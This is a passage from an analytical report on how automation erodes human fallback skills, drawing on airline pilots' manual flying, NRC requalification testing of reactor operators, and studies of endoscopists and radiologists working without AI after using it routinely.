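Percentages taken from accidents can also mislead. *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, a paper that the United States and three other countries submitted in 2019 to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reports that an error in manual flying caused or contributed to 92 percent of the world's accidents related to managing the flight path between 2009 and 2016. This figure is not strong evidence of lost skill, because a crew that has such an accident has almost by definition flown badly at some point. It also leaves out every flight on which a pilot took over and nothing happened, and an estimate of how often takeovers fail would have to include those flights.

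French inspectors watched crews on about 80 of Air France's 350,000 flights a year. The BEA notes that crews know what an inspector expects and generally manage to provide it. By the time of the crash, inspectors had made no specific comments to the airline about weak crews. An internal Air France review, however, found that some long-haul pilots, and some who had come straight from flying school, flew poorly.

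### Three landings in 90 days

A *recency requirement* requires a person to have performed a task within a set period to remain qualified. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and three landings in their type of aircraft in the past 90 days, which they may do in an approved simulator. The rule is easy to enforce because airlines already log take-offs and landings.

The rule counts landings without assessing how well they were flown, and it does not specify how much of the flight a pilot must fly by hand. A pilot who switches off the autopilot just before touchdown gets the same credit as one who has flown the whole descent on raw data. The rule also does not cover navigation without the computer, hand flying at high altitude or the diagnosis of faulty instruments.

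All three pilots of Air France 447 had made more than three take-offs and landings in the previous three months:

| Pilot | Flying hours | Take-offs | Landings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captain | 168 | 6 | 8 |
| Co-pilot in the left seat | 99 | 5 | 6 |
| Co-pilot in the right seat, who was flying | 191 | 8 | 7 |

The co-pilot in the left seat had not landed an A330 since 9 March, so he flew the outward leg to Rio to keep his qualification current. That landing could not have prepared him for what happened on the way back. If the co-pilot in the right seat flew by hand for five minutes around each take-off and landing, which is only a guess, he had about 75 minutes of practice in 191 hours of flying, or less than 1 percent.

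The long-haul pilots in the Munich simulator study also averaged well over three landings in 90 days, yet they followed the radio beams less accurately than short-haul pilots. A recency requirement can identify pilots who have hardly flown, but it can't show which of the pilots who meet it are losing skill.

### What US auditors found

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, has known about the problem since at least 1996, when its specialists reported weaknesses in how crews managed automation. In January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash, it issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand, in training and on ordinary flights. That September, a joint working group of officials, researchers and industry representatives reported that pilots relied too much on automation and had weaknesses in manual handling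 and in awareness of speed and altitude. The group wanted the FAA to set standards or guidance for maintaining manual skills. In November, the FAA published a rule that added hand-flown exercises to pilot training and gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

The NTSB's slides on Asiana cite the alert and the new training rule as evidence that the FAA had addressed the need for more manual flying. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General then checked whether the FAA knew if these measures were working. Its auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and reported the results in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016).

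The FAA had no way to measure how often pilots flew by hand, and it had not determined whether its alert had led to more hand flying. Senior officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90 percent of the time but told the auditors that there was no industry-wide analysis to confirm this. Even a correct average would not show the difference in how much practice short-haul and long-haul pilots get.

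Most of the airlines did not know either, since only two of the nine analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. With so small a sample, the true share of US airlines that did so could be anywhere from a few percent to more than half. Two of the nine discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of those restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its senior managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

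Training records were not much more useful. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors examined mentioned monitoring. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to spend flying by hand. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess a pilot's monitoring, other than by listening for the remarks pilots make when they notice or change something.

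Regular proficiency checks do not fill the gap, because an airline's pilots could all pass them while showing little of how well they fly without automation. The FAA's requirements allowed different levels of automation in the manoeuvres, and an examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes.

The auditors asked for standards to determine whether pilots had enough opportunity to develop, maintain and demonstrate manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to its 2013 training rule. The auditors replied that the agency had not explained how it knew the extra exercises would be enough, and they left the recommendation open. They also wanted measures airlines could use to evaluate monitoring. The FAA offered to define the pilots' duties but did not accept measures as the basis for training.

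### Advice without a number

After a second alert in 2017, the FAA paid for MITRE's *SAFO Survey for Training*, which asked airlines what actions they had taken in response. The answers are useful for tracking policy, but pilots may not fly any differently after an airline changes its manual.

The FAA gives its fullest advice in *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular, which airlines do not have to follow. The FAA acknowledges there that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually just the take-off and landing. It still expects every pilot to be able to fly manually at any time, for a whole flight if necessary. It advises airlines to let pilots hand-fly entire departures and arrivals from time to time, with different combinations of the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle switched off. Long-haul flights carry extra pilots so that the crew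 can rest, and the FAA wants airlines to make sure these pilots also get regular time at the controls.

Pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises well and repeat them often, so a good score may not reflect their underlying skill. In the circular, the FAA also suggests adding unexpected tasks to tests, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, autothrottle or help from air traffic control.

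The FAA advises against quotas such as ten hours of hand flying a month unless scientific evidence supports them. This is reasonable, because Ebbatson's results favour recent practice but do not show how much is enough. Without a number, however, neither an airline nor an inspector can easily tell when pilots are getting too little practice. US rules for reactor operators do set a minimum number of shifts, although that number is also partly a matter of judgement.

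### The wider picture since 2019

The four countries that wrote to ICAO in 2019 wanted it to find out how widespread dependence on automation was by examining training and airline policies in a representative sample of countries. An ICAO working group later studied the question. *ICAO Study* (Massy-Beresford and Broderick) reports the group's main finding that flight deck technology had advanced without enough matching training or guidance, leaving many pilots too reliant on automation and weak in basic hand flying. *Automation Dependence Evident Globally, ICAO Study Suggests* (Massy-Beresford) reports that the group found this around the world.

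Airlines' policies partly explain why. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* describes a 2019 survey of pilots by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. Only 36 percent said their airline's policy supported unrestricted manual flying, and 92 percent wanted training to emphasize unexpected changes between automatic and manual flight more.

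European policies vary just as much. In June 2025, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) updated its advice in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025). It found that some operators require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about extensive hand flying with passengers on board and wants airlines to assess carefully when it is appropriate. Its recommendations are voluntary too.

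Later in 2025, Sunjoo Advani, who runs the consultancy International Development of Technology, presented a survey of airline training managers and chief pilots he had prepared with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) gives the number of airlines surveyed as 23 in one place and 22 in another. About 30 percent of respondents, or seven airlines, admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots flew by hand. All the European respondents claimed to know, though Advani doubted some of their answers.

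The sample is too small to represent the industry, and the respondents were often responsible for the training they described. But managers have little reason to exaggerate how little they know, so the 30 percent figure is probably not an overestimate for these airlines.

Much of the recent debate still relies on experts' impressions. In October 2026, Mohan Ranganathan, a safety consultant and former Boeing instructor, argued in The New Indian Express article *Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills* that manual skills are in decline. The largest US pilots' union wants more hand flying, according to Flying's *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills*. The union cites safety data, but it is also campaigning against single-pilot airliners, so it has an interest in stressing the importance of pilots' skills.

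### Measuring hand flying from recorded data

Airlines could replace much of this guesswork with data they already collect. In *flight-data monitoring*, they routinely analyse recordings from ordinary flights, usually to find events such as hard landings or excessive speed. The recorder on Air France 447 stored 1,300 parameters, including how the pilots moved the controls.

An airline could use such recordings to calculate how many minutes each pilot flew by hand in a month, during which parts of the flight, and with which aids switched off. It could also measure how far the aircraft strayed from its target speed and path during those minutes, much as Ebbatson did in the simulator. If the airline removed pilots' names, it could still follow the trend for the whole group but could not offer extra practice to the individuals who needed it.

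Advani described an analysis of this kind at one airline outside Europe. After disconnecting the autopilot on approach, 25 to 30 percent of the pilots used a significant amount of rudder, which is poor technique in that situation. Their landings were not necessarily classed as bad, so a system that flagged only bad landings could have missed the problem.

EASA recommends that airlines use flight data to compare deviations with their average precision and adjust their policies on hand flying accordingly. Autopilots generally fly more precisely than people, so an airline that encourages hand flying will probably see more deviations at first, even if its pilots are improving. It would learn more by comparing hand-flown approaches with earlier hand-flown approaches in similar weather. Pilots also choose when to disconnect the autopilot, and they may do so mostly on calm days when they feel confident.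 Data from ordinary flights is therefore a poor guide to how they would handle a sudden failure in bad weather, so airlines would still need simulator tests.

Monitoring can also discourage the manual flying it is supposed to measure. One comment in Advani's survey was that pilots are afraid to fly by hand because a deviation might show up in the monitoring data and make them look like "the bad guys". If pilots leave the autopilot on to avoid that risk, the airline records fewer deviations, and its managers may conclude that standards are rising even though pilots are getting less practice.

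Another comment was that inexperienced pilots practise flying by hand less than experienced ones. They have the most to learn, and probably the most to fear from a recording that shows them flying badly. Nobody knows how common this fear is, since the evidence is a few comments from managers rather than a survey of pilots. Advani announced an anonymous survey for 2026, in which respondents should find it easier to be frank.

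Airlines could reduce the problem by recording the amount of hand flying separately from its quality, and by treating small deviations as a reason for training rather than criticism. Advani also wants safety and training departments to work together more closely. A safety department may tell trainers to fix hard landings without being able to explain what causes them.

### If flying keeps getting safer, does lost skill matter?

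Flying became much safer during the decades in which automation spread, so a loss of manual skill may be acceptable. ICAO's *Safety Report* (2024) gives rates of 1.87 accidents per million departures and 17 deaths per billion passengers for 2023, both the lowest in five years. EASA credits automation with a substantial part of the long-term improvement, because it makes routine flying more precise and leaves fewer opportunities for error. Christopher Hart, acting chairman of the NTSB, also said when presenting the findings on Asiana that automation had made aviation safer, but that people still had to be in charge of it.

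This is a convincing argument for using automation. Other things, including engines and training, improved in the same period, so automation cannot explain all of the improvement, but few people in aviation would want to remove it. If it prevents ten accidents for every one that an out-of-practice pilot causes, passengers are much better off.

The argument does not show that fallback capacity is intact. If automation fails less often, the accident rate can stay the same even as pilots get worse at taking over. In the invented example above, it stayed the same while pilots became twice as likely to fail. Past accident rates also reflect automation that has mostly failed on one aircraft at a time. A faulty software update could force many crews to take over on the same day, and past rates are a poor guide to how many of them would cope.

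The objection does limit how much practice is worth having in the air. Suppose the automation causes a dangerous problem once in 200,000 flights, and extra hand flying reduces the share of these problems that crews fail to handle from one in 50 to one in 100. The practice then prevents one accident in every 20 million flights. If the extra hand flying with passengers on board caused accidents more often than that, it would do more harm than good. This limit would fall as the automation became more reliable, which is a good reason for EASA's caution about when pilots should practise.

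Pilots can practise in a simulator without putting passengers at risk, but Advani considers simulators too forgiving to replace real flying entirely. They lack real weather, fatigue and surprise, and he thinks pilots build confidence mainly in the air.

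## Reactor operators: required practice and annual tests

US reactor operators must do considerably more to stay qualified than airline pilots, who must make three take-offs and landings in 90 days. Operators must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter and pass an annual test in which they handle simulated emergencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them, collects the test failure rate at each plant and takes action if it is too high. This rate is probably the closest thing to an official indicator of fallback capacity.

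Automatic systems respond first to many reactor faults. They can shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling without operator action. Operators have to notice when one of these systems fails and do its job by hand, which they rarely get to practise outside a simulator.

### What operators must do to stay qualified

The NRC licenses operators, who work the controls, and senior operators, who may also direct other people at the controls. *Operators' Licenses*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the conditions for both licenses. A license lasts six years and is valid only for the plant named on it.

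To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. A shift counts only if the operator fills a crew position that requires a licence and is responsible for its duties. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under the direction of a qualified colleague before resuming. Those hours must include a tour of the whole plant and all the steps of a shift handover.

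The shift requirement keeps operators familiar with the plant but does little to prepare them for emergencies. An operator could spend all 56 or 60 hours watching a reactor run steadily at full power. The requirement also allows long gaps between shifts, since someone who works seven shifts in the first week of January need not work another until the last week of June.

Operators prepare for emergencies through *requalification*, the continuing training and testing of licence holders. The rules list 27 operations and faults, of which operators must practise 12 every year and the other 15 every two years. The annual ones include starting up the reactor, changing its power with the control rods in manual, and coping with a loss of coolant or electricity. The two-yearly ones include a control rod that will not move and a fault in an automatic system that regulates the nuclear reaction. Operators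 can use a simulator for anything they cannot do at the plant. A plant does not have to follow the list exactly if the NRC approves a programme the plant has built from its own analysis of the job.

Operators must also pass a written examination in each two-year programme and an operating test every calendar year. In one part of the operating test, each operator does at least five short tasks alone. In at least two of the five, the usual method does not work and the operator has to find another approved one. In comments on draft NRC standards, the Texas nuclear plant CPNPP gave an example of a critical step in such a task: stopping the main coolant pumps after a small leak, once conditions call for it.

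### One simulator test

The other part of the operating test takes place in a simulator, usually a working copy of the plant's own control room. Plants normally write, run and grade these tests themselves. The NRC conducts the test itself when it has lost confidence in a plant's testing or thinks an inspection would not reveal enough. Its *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* explains how it does this.

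A crew that normally works together, usually no more than five people, goes through two scenarios of 45 to 60 minutes each. Each scenario contains five to eight malfunctions, and the crew spends 40 to 70 percent of the time using emergency procedures.

An invented example that fits these limits might begin at full power with one pump out of service for repair. A water-level instrument fails, so an operator has to control the water supply by hand. Then a cooling pump stops. While the crew deals with that, a pipe starts to leak reactor coolant, and the leak grows until the reactor shuts down. An emergency pump then fails to start automatically, and a valve that should seal the containment building stays open.

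The examiners designate the necessary actions that are critical to the plant's safety as *critical tasks*, and each scenario has two to five. In the example, these would be starting the emergency pump and closing the valve. Each critical task needs a limit that separates success from failure. The NRC warns against a standard such as "start the pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch", because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have met it. The standard must also give the lowest acceptable pressure. After the scenario, the examiners can add or remove critical tasks if events took an unexpected course.

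The examiners then grade the crew as a whole on diagnosis, understanding of the plant, use of procedures, operation of the controls, teamwork and communication. They score several questions in each area from 1 to 3. One question is whether the crew took manual control of automatic functions when appropriate. The crew scores 3 if all the operators did so smoothly and without help, 2 if some were slow or needed prompting, and 1 if it failed to take over a system important to safety despite having ample time and information.

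A score of 1 has to involve at least one critical task. A crew fails if it gets two such scores in the same area, or one for a mistake that the examiners think endangered the plant or the public. If one operator makes a mistake and a colleague corrects it in time, the crew can still pass. Scoring the crew as a whole is a sensible way to measure fallback capacity, because its members would respond to a real emergency together.

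The crew grade can hide a weak operator, so the examiners also follow up on individuals. Before they pass or fail anyone who made a serious mistake, they question that person to find out how far the gap in knowledge or skill extends, and they may run another scenario if the answers do not settle it.

Operators who fail must stop licensed work, retrain and pass a new test before they return. If a crew fails, all its members must do this. The new test may not reuse the old one, and each simulated fault must change enough to need a different response. If the NRC ran the test, it normally gives a second one about six months later and, if necessary, a third about six months after that. An operator who fails a third time can lose the licence.

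### From failed tests to inspection findings

An NRC inspector receives each plant's results and calculates the share of operators who failed any part of the examination and the share of crews that failed in the simulator. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024) and *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2019) give the thresholds for these failure rates. The NRC grades its findings by colour, with Green the least serious and White the next.

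| Share of operators or crews that failed | Consequence for the plant |
| --- | --- |
| 20% or less | No finding, but those who failed must retrain and pass a new test |
| More than 20%, up to 40% | Green finding |
| More than 40% | White finding, which leads to an extra inspection |
| 50% or more | The NRC may also inspect the plant's whole training system |

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) explains that a high failure rate can justify a White finding by itself, even if no operator has made a serious mistake at the plant, because weak training makes future mistakes more likely. The thresholds apply to everyone with a licence, including office staff whose licences are inactive, because they could be back on shift after 40 supervised hours.

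The thresholds rest on what the NRC calls "expert judgement", and the White threshold is double the lower one. The agency says that experience has shown them to work. In 2005, the NRC issued a White finding if more than 25 percent of operators failed, but by January 2012, according to the NRC (2011), more than 40 percent had to fail. A plant where 30 percent failed would have received a White finding under the old rule and would receive a Green one now, so a fall in White findings over that period would not show that operators had improved. The NRC still applies the old 25 percent limit in tests it runs itself, judging a training programme unsatisfactory if more operators than that fail.

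### What the published numbers show

The NRC does not appear to publish a national failure rate for requalification. Its *Examination Schedule and Results* gives results for people seeking a first licence, but for requalification it lists only the inspection schedule. The NRC reports pass rates of about 98 to 100 percent for operators and 96 to 100 percent for senior operators on the operating test for a first licence. These people have just finished training, so their results don't measure how well skills last.

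Some indirect evidence suggests that very high failure rates are uncommon. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 85 of the 94 operating commercial reactors were in the NRC's top performance category in 2024. The other nine were one category lower because of one or two problems of low safety significance. A White finding would normally take a reactor out of the top category, so few reactors, if any, can have had failure rates above 40 percent. In fiscal year 2016, the NRC inspected requalification at about 45 percent of reactors and recorded nine findings or violations, but these can also concern faulty tests or poor security.

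A single plant has too few crews for its failure rate to show a gradual decline in skill. The NRC issues a White finding only if more than 40 percent of crews fail, which means at least three crews at a plant with five or six. If each of six crews has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least three fail in the same year is about 2 percent. If their skill declines until each has a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance of a White finding rises only to about 10 percent. The plant could easily go several years without one, although its crews had become twice as likely to fail.

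Combining the results of many plants would solve this problem. Across 50 plants like the one in the example, the expected number of failed crews would rise from 30 to 60 out of 300, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. The NRC already collects the numbers and budgets only about two hours a year per training programme to do so. The detailed scores could be even more useful, because a drift from 3 to 2 would show a decline while almost every crew was still passing.

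Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a newer set of rules for commercial plants, may make trends easier to follow because it requires plants to promptly send the NRC a summary of each operator's results. But the examination it describes takes place every two years, so the results would arrive less often.

### What a pass leaves out

A simulator test shows well whether a crew that expects trouble can deal with it. The operators know they are being tested and that several things will go wrong within the hour. A real fault may come at night after months without incident. The test can detect skill atrophy and never-skilling, but it is much less informative about the out-of-the-loop problem and automation bias. The 747 pilots in the NASA experiment faced a harder test in this respect, because their instruments failed without warning.

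Nerves could make a crew do worse in a test than at work, and the NRC asks its examiners to watch for stress. But crews also expect trouble during a test, which probably improves their results more than nerves worsen them, so the results are more likely to overstate fallback capacity than to understate it. Inspectors also spend about 16 hours a year at each site watching operators in the real control room, preferably during riskier work such as a start-up. Much of that work is planned, so these observations do not show how operators respond to surprise either.

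The content of the test is also fairly predictable. For an NRC-run examination, a plant needs a bank of at least 25 scenarios, growing to at least 30, and at least 80 percent of the test outline must reflect the latest round of training. Plants test their crews in different weeks, and slightly less than half of the simulated events may repeat ones that earlier crews faced. In one case of excessive repetition, inspectors and the plant found that operators scored about as well on the new material as on the repeated material. That is reassuring, but if nearly everyone does well on everything, we would expect similar scores even if some operators had seen the questions. At another plant, breaches of test security affected most or all of the operators, and the NRC issued a White finding.

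A more basic limitation is that every scenario must fit within the simulator's capability and the plant's written procedures. This restriction makes grading fairer, because examiners can compare what the crew did with what the procedures required, but it also excludes faults nobody has foreseen. Training on familiar failures did not seem to help the 747 pilots with unfamiliar ones, and if reactor operators have the same difficulty, a test built from known procedures would not reveal it.

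Plants write and grade the tests themselves, and a high failure rate counts against them, so they also have a reason to make the tests easy. To limit this, the NRC expects at least five malfunctions and two critical tasks in each scenario. Every two years, its inspectors review a sample of the tests and check whether they agree with the grades. A plant also gets a White finding if more than 40 percent of the reviewed material is flawed. The NRC Office of the Inspector General judged the agency's oversight of licensing examinations effective and reliable, but warned that gaps in the examination standards could lead to errors in requalification decisions.

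Finally, the test measures ability on one day. The rule requires one test per calendar year, so an operator could take one in January and the next in December of the following year, though plants typically leave about a year between tests. Gan and Gan argue that such rules should secure enough ability to last until help arrives, which also requires knowing how quickly the skill fades.

### Why the scheme is affordable, and where it might be copied

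The NRC has fewer than 100 reactors to oversee. It budgets roughly 80 hours a year for inspecting operators' training and performance at a typical site with one training programme. The plants bear most of the cost, including the simulator, but each needs to simulate only one control room. The job changes slowly enough for a bank of scenarios to stay useful for years. The NRC can enforce the results because nobody may operate a reactor without a licence.

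Airlines come closest to meeting these conditions. They already have simulators, regular checks and licensed pilots, so the FAA could probably set a failure threshold for unannounced tests of manual flying at fairly low cost. Medicine would be harder, because doctors work at many more sites and a medical licence covers a wide range of work. But a hospital could still bar doctors from a specific procedure until they pass a test without the automated aid.

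Software companies have no state licence to withhold, but they could allow only people who pass an annual test to approve changes to important code. Keeping the test relevant would be harder. A reactor's controls may stay much the same for years, while programmers' tools and code can change within months, so a company would have to keep writing new tests and could not easily compare results from year to year.

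## Endoscopists working without AI after using it routinely

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back out. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer if not removed.

AI systems for colonoscopy analyse the live video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining of the bowel. The endoscopist decides whether each one is a real polyp. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the endoscopist still has to steer the tube and look behind the folds of the bowel.

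Researchers can measure endoscopists' unaided performance from their ordinary work, without a simulator, by using the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. A single examination is little evidence of skill, because nobody knows how many adenomas the patient has. Over many similar patients, though, an endoscopist with a higher rate is probably missing fewer adenomas, and large studies have linked higher rates to fewer later cancers. The rate counts finding one adenoma the same as finding five, and it depends heavily on who the patients are.

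### Four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared experienced endoscopists' unaided work before and after AI became part of their routine. Four Polish centres introduced the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021 for a trial of its benefits. The trial assigned AI by date, with the software switching on automatically for every patient on some days and staying off on others. Colonoscopies on the days without AI provided a continuing sample of unaided work.

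The researchers compared that sample with colonoscopies from the three months or so before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

Working without AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients in the first period and 22.4 percent in the second. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for differences between patients and between endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma in the second period were 0.69 times those in the first, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, where 1 would mean no change.

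The fall was very uneven. The paper gives enough figures to work out the results at each centre:

| Centre | Before AI | Without AI, after its introduction | Change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |
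| All | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) | −6.0 |

Centre 3 started with by far the highest rate, and its rate fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, whether or not it introduces AI.

The detection rate for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall decline. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could easily be chance. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, so a few individuals or a single centre may be responsible for much of the result. That makes the result harder to generalise to other endoscopists, however many patients the study included.

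The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Advanced adenomas are the type most likely to become cancer, but they are so uncommon that the study could have missed a rise or fall of almost half.

### Explanations other than lost skill

The software switched on and off by date, so the fall cannot be due to endoscopists saving it for difficult patients and examining the easy ones unaided.

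Differences in the patients' sex and broad age group do not explain the drop in adenoma detection either. The second period had more men (45 percent, up from 38), who tend to have more adenomas, but its patients were also slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. Adjusting for these differences only changed the odds ratio from 0.70 to 0.69.

The patients may still have differed in ways that nobody recorded. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers did not know the reason for the examination for 35 percent of patients in the first period and 40 percent in the second, so they could not check this properly.

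The suspension also affected the endoscopists' workload. The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* reports that they performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived. The study's count rose from 795 to 1,382, including colonoscopies done with AI. Tired or hurried endoscopists might miss more. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and some of the extra ones presumably replaced screening work, so the total workload may have risen much less.

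*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, also provides some evidence against fatigue as an explanation for the Polish result. Without AI, detection was about the same in an endoscopist's first three procedures of the day (39.4 percent) as in later ones (40.9 percent). With AI, it fell from 49.9 to 39.9 percent. However, comparing procedures within a day doesn't show the effect of a busy winter, so heavier workload remains a possible explanation.

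The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who went without AI throughout, so it cannot rule out a general change between autumn and winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, lists such changes and seasonal variation among the remaining explanations. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who was also cautious about concluding that AI alone was the cause.

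The results on days with AI give another reason for doubt. On those days, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent without AI in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by about eight percentage points. If the endoscopists had become worse only on the days without AI, the rate on days with it should have been well above 28.4 percent. Both rates would have fallen if the patients had changed, or if the endoscopists had become less attentive in general and the software only partly made up for it. These data don't show which happened.

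### Effort or skill

Even if AI caused the whole fall, lack of practice is a poor explanation. The endoscopists each performed an average of about 34 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 42 in the first. They may also have lost some practice when screening was suspended. The paper plays down a general trend over time by arguing that the skills of such experienced people would be unlikely to change much in a few months, but this reasoning counts equally against skill atrophy.

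Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when deciding without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. An endoscopist used to waiting for the AI to draw a box on the screen may search less thoroughly without it. This would harm patients as much as a loss of skill would, but a reminder or a change of routine might be enough to fix it.

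The researchers did not record how long the endoscopists took to withdraw the tube, which would have been a useful clue because an endoscopist who is making less effort may finish sooner. The endoscopists also knew whether the AI was on, so they may have treated the days without it differently.

### The letters and the reply

In December 2025 the journal published several letters about the study. In one with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to treating the result as a reason to retreat from AI. They think endoscopists may be moving their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining and deciding which growths matter. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities needed when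 the AI is absent or wrong.

This is a sensible view of the division of labour, but nobody measured whether the Polish endoscopists got better at anything else. If they had exposed more of the lining, that should also have helped their detection rate without AI.

The gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried in their letter. They pointed out that the software does not warn endoscopists when they have failed to expose part of the lining or have withdrawn the tube too fast. They were also concerned about sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that can lead to cancer. The study did not include these lesions in its detection rate.

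In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss might be larger for these lesions, which take more effort to spot. They described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. They also suggested that trials of AI may have overestimated its benefit, because endoscopists in the comparison groups may have performed worse than usual after using AI on other patients.

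### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

The study closest to such a trial so far found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, rather than an adenoma, which would have required a laboratory report.

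| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced group improved with AI. Their detection rate was higher after AI was removed than at the start, but mainly because three endoscopists with low detection rates performed few colonoscopies in the last phase. Almost none of that gain remained once the analysis allowed for differences between endoscopists. Among the experienced endoscopists, three got worse between the first and last phases and three got better.

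This trial does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. The experienced endoscopists also did no better while the AI was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it, and people who pay little attention to an aid are unlikely to become dependent on it.

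Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish study to timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. A loss that appears while endoscopists are using AI might therefore disappear soon after they stop.

A Japanese study is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one hospital from 2021 to 2023. The hospital had AI in half its endoscopy rooms, so aided and unaided colonoscopies took place side by side, as in Poland. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al (2026)* gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

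The researchers tracked detection with a running total that rises when endoscopists find adenomas more often than a target rate and falls when they find them less often. Without AI, endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent continued to improve, while those who had started lower showed no significant change. Over three years, endoscopists could improve through ordinary experience, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The study also covered only one hospital, so its results may not apply to others.

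### Radiologists rereading their own scans

*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of changing patients by using the same scans throughout. Three senior radiologists had read 980 chest scans before they had access to AI. After using AI for about 26 months to look for nodules (small spots in the lung), they stopped and reread the scans they had read earlier, then read them again after three months without AI.

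They reported at least one nodule in 37.8 percent of scans originally, 26.5 percent just after stopping, and 43.2 percent three months later. Most of the change was in nodules no bigger than 5 millimetres.

The drop is larger than the Polish one, and a change in patients cannot explain it. But nobody established which scans contained nodules, so the radiologists may have missed real ones at the second reading or reported false ones at the first and third. The first reading was part of their ordinary work, while the other two were for research and used the images alone. Some radiologists may have remembered scans from three months earlier. The last rate was also higher than the first, so something besides the return of an old skill probably changed, perhaps how willing they were to report a tiny spot.

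If the recovery is real, it took no more than three months without AI. That fits a change in search habits or attention better than the loss of a skill that takes years to learn. However, only three people took part, and there was no comparison group that kept using AI.

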